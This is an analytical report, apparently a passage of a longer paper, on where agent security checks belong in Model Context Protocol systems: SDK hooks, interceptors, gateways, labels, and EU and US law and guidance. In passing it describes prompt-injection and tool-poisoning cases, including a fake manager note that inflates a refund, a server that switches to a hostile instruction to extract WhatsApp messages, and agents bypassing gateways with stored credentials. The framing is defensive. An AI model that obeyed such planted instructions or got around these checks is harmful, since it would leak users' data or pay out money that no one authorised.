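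A product can also answer permission requests automatically. Rivet's *Approvals* says that the default policy in the company's product agentOS, allow_all, picks "allow once" whenever that option is available. Rivet notes that this doesn't widen the agent's access to files or the network, so other limits still apply. Even so, agentOS uses a shared format for asking permission and approves every request until a developer changes the setting. A design document for version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol is more careful about requests the client can't understand. The client should show a general prompt, or decline if its policy says so.

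A tool annotation is a claim by the server's author about what a tool does. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy points out that server authors write the annotations into the tool's definition themselves, and that many developers have mistaken them for a permission system. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, finds that most servers leave them out.

Codex and other products use the labels to decide when to show a prompt, and a hook's rules could use them too. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations gives the example of blocking tools with outside connections once a session has touched private data. The post also offers a useful test for new labels. If a label protects people only when it is true, its designers want a guarantee, which they should put in the authorization layer or the software that runs the tool.

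Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps when they used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. Current labels describe only the tool, but the new ones would also describe what it returns, since one search can bring back both a public page and a private email. The summary of *SEP-1862*, a related MCP proposal, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside content and signs of malicious activity. The labels persist as the agent works, so if it reads a payroll file labeled sensitive and tries to email a stranger ten steps later, the host application can refuse.

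This would help with the calendar invitation that contains a request for somebody's salary, because neither server involved is malicious. The payroll server would mark its data as sensitive, and the calendar server would mark the invitation as outside content. A malicious server would leave the labels off. Lasting labels also have a drawback in long sessions, since one sensitive file early in the day could trigger a prompt for every email afterwards. The proposal was a draft in April, and it too was missing from the November index.

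### Enforcement outside both the SDK and the application

A company can also treat agent security as a networking problem. It assumes that an agent may misbehave no matter what its code contains, so it controls which services the agent can reach and by which route, usually with a gateway. *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*, a post about Amazon's platform for running agents, describes companies where hundreds of agents need thousands of MCP tools from different teams. The platform runs interceptors at a gateway, so these companies don't depend on every team adding them to its own agents.

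An agent can bypass a gateway if its machine holds the password for the service behind it. It could, for example, call a refund service directly from its command line. Mandato's proxy, from August 2026, prevents this because the servers accept calls only from the proxy. This is stronger than a client-side SDK check, since neither the agent nor the application's developers can turn it off.

Making one proxy the only caller has drawbacks. If the proxy fails, every agent behind it stops working. Anyone who steals the proxy's credentials can reach every server. The servers also can't apply rules about individual users unless the proxy passes on each user's identity.

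A gateway elsewhere on the network can't inspect actions that stay on the agent's machine, such as deleting a file with a terminal command, editing the agent's own configuration or calling a local server over stdio. OX Security's attacks on Windsurf ended by starting a local program, so a gateway could at most have blocked what that program did online afterwards. Local actions need a sandbox or a check in the host application. A sidecar can check local MCP servers' messages if somebody routes them through it, but it won't check terminal commands.

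### One refund request through a hook

Suppose a shop runs a support agent on an SDK that has a standard hook. A customer asks for a refund on a £40 kettle. Her message includes what looks like a note from the manager promising £400, and the model proposes a call to the refund tool with the amount 400.

The shop's developers have attached a validator that allows refunds of up to £100. The SDK builds the message, reaches the hook and gives the validator the tool's name and arguments. The validator compares the requested £400 with the £100 limit and returns a fail. The SDK doesn't send the call, and the application receives the reason for the failure.

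An employee might now approve the refund, but the interceptor draft only lets a validator pass or fail a message, not hold it until a manager responds. The application has to collect the approval itself and resend the call with evidence of approval that the validator will accept.

The result depends on the state of the rule.

| State of the rule | Refund of £40 | Refund of £400 |
|---|---|---|
| Present and enforcing | Paid | Refused |
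| Present, in audit mode | Paid | Paid, with a log entry |
| Absent | Paid | Paid |
| Crashed, failOpen set to false | Refused | Refused |
| Crashed, failOpen set to true | Paid | Paid |

Only the first row gives the shop what it wants. Even there, a £90 refund for the £40 kettle would pass. To stop that, the validator would have to look up the order's price, and only the shop's own developers can set up that lookup.

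WorkOS reports that people who build interceptors disagree about how to handle risky tools. Some want to hide them from the model, because an attacker can't get a model to call a tool it hasn't been shown. Others prefer to check each call, because whether to allow it may depend on the arguments. In the refund example, hiding the tool would stop the £40 payment as well as the £400 one, so a shop that wants its agent to pay small refunds has to check each call. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours shouldn't have the refund tool.

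When the rule crashes, the hook can either block the refund or allow it. Blocking makes customers wait for their £40 until somebody repairs the rule or pays them by hand, but if the hook allows refunds, anyone who can make the rule crash or time out could get £400. Blocking is clearly better for refunds, though it could be the more dangerous choice for an agent that switches off an overheating machine. The draft blocks by default and has a separate setting for each interceptor, which is sensible because the person who writes a rule usually knows what the tool does.

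Interceptors don't solve the harder case, the row with no rule. Under the current draft, a hook with no rule attached allows every call. The SDK's maintainers could instead have it refuse any call that might change something until the developer attached a rule or explicitly opted out in code. The shop's developers would then discover the missing limit on their first test refund.

To do this, the SDK would need to identify which tools can change something, and the only general source of that information is the server's labels. The "destructive" label would be a poor choice because it separates destructive changes from additive ones, and an honest author might well regard a refund as an added payment. The "read-only" label works better because unlabelled tools are treated as able to make changes, but it still depends on an honest server.

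Refusing by default would also stop many working products as soon as they updated, and some of their developers would respond by pasting in a rule that allows everything, which is Rivet's default. A rule's author can decide what should happen if the rule fails, but if nobody has written a rule, the SDK's maintainers have to decide what happens.

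## Who is responsible under law and official guidance

Who is responsible for a missing safety check is mostly a legal question, separate from the engineering question of where the check works best. An SDK's maintainers may owe nothing for leaving out a line of code that could have prevented an accident. A company that sells an agent may have to pay for a flaw in code that none of its employees has read.

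### What the SDK licences disclaim

The official MCP SDKs are released under permissive open-source licences, mainly MIT and Apache 2.0. Anyone may use the code, change it and sell products that contain it. The code is provided "as is", with no promise that it is safe, and the licences exclude the authors' liability for damage as far as the law allows.

These terms are normal for software that people give away. If an attacker gets into a company's agent through the SDK, the company has little chance of recovering its losses from the SDK's makers. But the company's own customers never accepted the SDK's licence, so the disclaimer doesn't protect the company from their claims. The library makers told OX Security that their design leaves responsibility with application developers, and the licences have much the same effect in contract.

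### The product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, defined as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells an agent under its own name is therefore a manufacturer, even if outsiders wrote most of the code.

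The manufacturer must assess the product's risks. It must deliver the product with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities where the assessment shows that these requirements are relevant. The manufacturer and a business customer can agree on other defaults only if the product is tailor-made.

The requirements apply to the finished product, so a company can comply despite a permissive SDK default by putting its own restriction in front of it. The risk assessment must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. To this extent, the law supports the view that context should decide. For example, the same SDK behaviour might be acceptable in a coding assistant on its owner's laptop but not behind a settings page that strangers can open.

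The company must also take care with the components it builds into its product, including free ones. The act's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest checking that a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra tests. A company that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainers, deal with it in its own product and share any fix it has written.

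This matters for the stdio dispute because the act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't depend on whether the component's developers intended the behaviour. Even if they replied that the SDK works as designed, as Anthropic told OX, the company would still have to make its product safe.

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The duty covers products sold before that date too. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vulnerability found through good-faith research doesn't normally trigger it. Tests like those OX ran on live services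 would therefore not trigger the duty by themselves, but a criminal's use of the same flaw would.

Manufacturers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The 2.5% limit applies once turnover passes €600 million.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act does not cover every agent. Software that people reach only through a browser is not itself a covered product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. But if a company sells a desktop agent that can't work without the company's own cloud service, the act covers both the agent and the service. Two companies that build similar agents on the same SDK could therefore have different duties if one offers its agent only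 through a browser and the other sells a desktop version.

### The free SDK under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union act applies to free software only when somebody supplies it commercially. Under its recitals, a free component meant for other companies' products counts as on the market only if its original maker monetises it. A project doesn't become commercial just because companies fund it or contribute code. The act also doesn't apply to people who contribute code to free software they aren't responsible for.

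On this reading, the official MCP SDKs are not products on the market, and their maintainers have no legal duty to give them secure defaults. The act sets lighter rules for an "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The Linux Foundation, which houses the Agentic AI Foundation, is an obvious candidate.

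A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. These duties, including the reporting, start on 11 December 2027. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaching any of them.

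MCP's existing security policy probably covers vulnerability handling. But a steward has no specific duty regarding an SDK's default behavior. An authority could ask the steward how it deals with the risk from stdio launches, but it couldn't fine the steward for leaving the default unchanged.

It isn't always clear who counts as commercial. One sign, according to the recitals, is an intention to make money, for instance by offering a software platform through which the maker sells other services. Anthropic sells services that use MCP, so someone could have argued that it counted as commercial while it owned the project. The donation to the foundation weakens that argument. A company that sells a paid edition of an SDK looks much more like a manufacturer.

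The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, but the guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists steward status among the industry concerns that the guidance leaves unresolved.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

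The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly a tool for authorities. People who suffer harm can use the new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), to claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a May 2026 correction. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

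Software counts as a product under the directive, and an SDK inside an agent is a component. The company that sells the agent is liable for damage caused by a defective component it built in. The component's manufacturer can also be liable, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. Neither can use a contract to limit its liability to that person, so an "as is" clause wouldn't protect a commercial SDK vendor.

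The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the official SDK qualifies, its developers aren't liable under the directive, and the injured person has to seek compensation from the company.

A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the product containing it. A commercial SDK vendor would therefore argue, much as the library makers did in reply to OX, that the application's designers let a stranger fill in the command. The injured person could answer that an SDK that starts any program by default is itself defective. No court has had a chance to settle this because the rules are so new.

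The vendor might also cite a recital, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, that treats the "mere source code of software" as information and not a product, since developers install the Python SDK largely as readable source code. This argument is probably weak, because the code runs as part of the agent once a developer has built it in.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. If a coding assistant wipes a company's repository, the company can't claim. If an attacker copies someone's private files without damaging them, the copying alone isn't covered either. These victims would have to rely on contract, data protection law or national negligence rules.

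The two laws also reinforce each other. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, although the company may rebut the presumption. Once the secure-default requirement applies, a breach of it could help an injured customer establish that the product was defective.

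### Suppliers under the AI Act

The AI Act's rule on suppliers applies only to high-risk systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or components for it, setting out the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the rule exists because the provider may be unable to meet its own duties without that help.

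Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so the maintainers of a free SDK don't have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to provide good documentation. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, reworded the rule but kept the exemption. It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

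A general agent can become high-risk if a customer changes its intended purpose. For example, an employer that changes an office assistant's purpose to ranking job applicants becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The assistant's maker must then give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system, as many makers of general agents will presumably do in their terms.

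CERRE warns that real supply chains are often more complex than the act's fixed roles. An MCP agent is an example, since its user may connect it to a stranger's server months after buying the agent, and the agent's maker may never have heard of the server's author.

### One sale and one attack

Suppose a company sells a desktop agent to households and small firms in the EU in 2028. The agent uses an unmodified official SDK that runs any command it receives. The company added a settings page for local servers that anyone on the same network can open. A stranger uses the page to enter a command that deletes a customer's family photos and her shop's accounts.

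| Law | What the company owes | What the SDK's side owes | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A secure default, care over components, a fix, and a report within 24 hours of learning of the attack | A steward's security policy, cooperation and limited reporting, with no fines | Who the steward is, and how much checking of a free component is enough |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for the photos but not for the shop's accounts | Nothing, if the SDK is non-commercial | For a commercial SDK, whether the defect lies in the SDK or in the agent's design |
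| AI Act, supplier rule | Nothing, unless the agent is high-risk | Nothing, because of the open-source exception | Whether a customer's use has made the agent high-risk |
| SDK licence | Nothing to the customer | No warranty | How far national law upholds the disclaimer |

The company has few good defenses. Under the European Union directive, it can't reduce its liability for the photos by blaming the attacker, because a defect also contributed to the harm. Arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect would be a weak defense, because OX had published its report two years earlier.

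Blaming the customer is a little more promising, since a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by connecting the machine to a public network against the instructions. But a manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable conditions, and after the LangFlow case the company would struggle to say that it hadn't expected a customer to do this.

The customer's position would be weaker if the company had placed the agent on the market in early 2027. She could still claim for the photos, and the company would still have to report the attack. But the secure-default requirement would apply only if the company had substantially modified the product after 11 December 2027. A security update that only reduces risk doesn't normally count as a substantial modification, so closing the settings page to strangers wouldn't create new duties for the company.

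### What official guidance asks of each party

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, on 20 May 2026. The NSA's document list labels joint publications as such, and it lists this one as the agency's own, not a joint advisory with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it credits to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre.

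TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that MCP's design shifts the security burden to implementation. This fairly reflects the NSA's description of the current situation. The agency finds that MCP leaves implementers to decide whether to tie a session to an identity, how strictly to check data and what to log. But the NSA also calls the protocol "underspecified" and wants clearer specifications and better validation tools, so it doesn't leave security entirely to application developers.

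Most of the recommendations are for organisations that adopt MCP. They should choose maintained servers, keep an inventory, install patches, run tools in sandboxes, filter outgoing traffic and scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers. Developers should check every call's inputs against a schema, expected ranges and the context in which the tool will run. None of the recommendations is specifically for SDK maintainers.

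Whoever deploys the agent is clearly responsible for following some of this advice. The NSA gives the example of a harmless weather server that somebody later reuses for sensitive data about people at a location. Neither the SDK's maintainers nor the server's original author could have known about the second use. Similarly, only the deploying organisation knows which of its data is public and which is medical.

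Other recommendations would be easier to follow in shared code. The NSA suggests adding signatures, expiry times and protection against replay (an attacker resending an old message) to MCP messages. This works only if both ends use the same format. A company can arrange that between its own clients and servers, but it can't make someone else's server check its signatures. The MCP specification would have to define the format, and the SDK maintainers could then implement it once.

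The NSA also describes a case in which responsibility is harder to assign. Researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless instruction at installation, switched to a hostile one after its second use, and got the agent to reveal messages. The user had approved the server, but not the new instruction. An SDK could detect the change, but the application would have to ask the user to approve it. The NSA identifies the missing approval as a problem but does not say whether the SDK or the application should fix it.

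Parts of the guidance are already out of date. It relies on the November 2025 specification, and its advice on session identifiers came two months before MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Its advice on sandboxes and logs doesn't depend on the specification version.

The NSA notes that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has raised closely related concerns about trust boundaries, permission scope and agent misuse in MCP systems. In its more general Secure by Design principles, CISA asks software manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with protective settings already on. These principles support safe defaults in agents that companies sell, but they apply less clearly to a free SDK, whose maintainers have users but no paying customers. All of this guidance is voluntary for private companies, although a court or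 a large customer might use it to judge whether a company had been careful.

### Where each rule puts the pressure

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing legal duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The paper is about companies that make, adapt and use AI models, but its principles are also useful for SDKs. The company that sells an agent controls how people use it and earns money from it, while the SDK's maintainers control the default. After OX's report, both can foresee the mistake. The AI companies that co-founded MCP's foundation also benefit when more developers adopt the protocol. The principles give each side some responsibility, but they support giving the seller the larger share.

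The economic case for making the seller liable is that it can do the most to manage the risk. It knows who will use the agent, and it can add a login, remove a feature, or include the cost of insurance in the price. It can also choose a different SDK, which should encourage maintainers to improve theirs. This pressure is limited, because a company working in Python or TypeScript has few alternatives as widely used as the official SDK.

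Seller liability also leads many companies to pay separately for the same repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each spend €5,000 restricting stdio launches, for a total of €5 million. If the maintainers could build a good opt-in for €50,000, each company would save money by contributing €50. But each can wait for the others to pay, and small companies may not know they have the problem.

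A legal duty on maintainers would address the common cause directly, but the cost would fall on people who may earn nothing from the software. Free-software developers raised this concern when the Cyber Resilience Act was first proposed in 2022. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) recounts that the final text and the Commission's guidance spared individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises. Maintainers who faced large claims might remove stdio support or publish the specification without any SDK. Developers would then write their own clients, probably with more mistakes.

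The argument about burdening volunteers is weaker for MCP, which large AI companies back. A modest duty on its foundation, such as publishing its reasons for every permissive default, would take little work and wouldn't apply to individual contributors. But even well-funded developers make security mistakes. The NSA's examples include a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code through unchecked input. Even with a duty to have safe defaults, someone would still need to test them.

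The European Union act offers a way to pay for that testing. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free software. Users of a component, including companies that build it into their products, could request and finance an attestation. Companies could then share the cost of examining an SDK they all depend on, and each could use the result as part of its own checks on components. For MCP, an attestation could cover the default settings and example code that conformance tests can miss. In September 2026, Fermigier reported that no attestation scheme existed yet.
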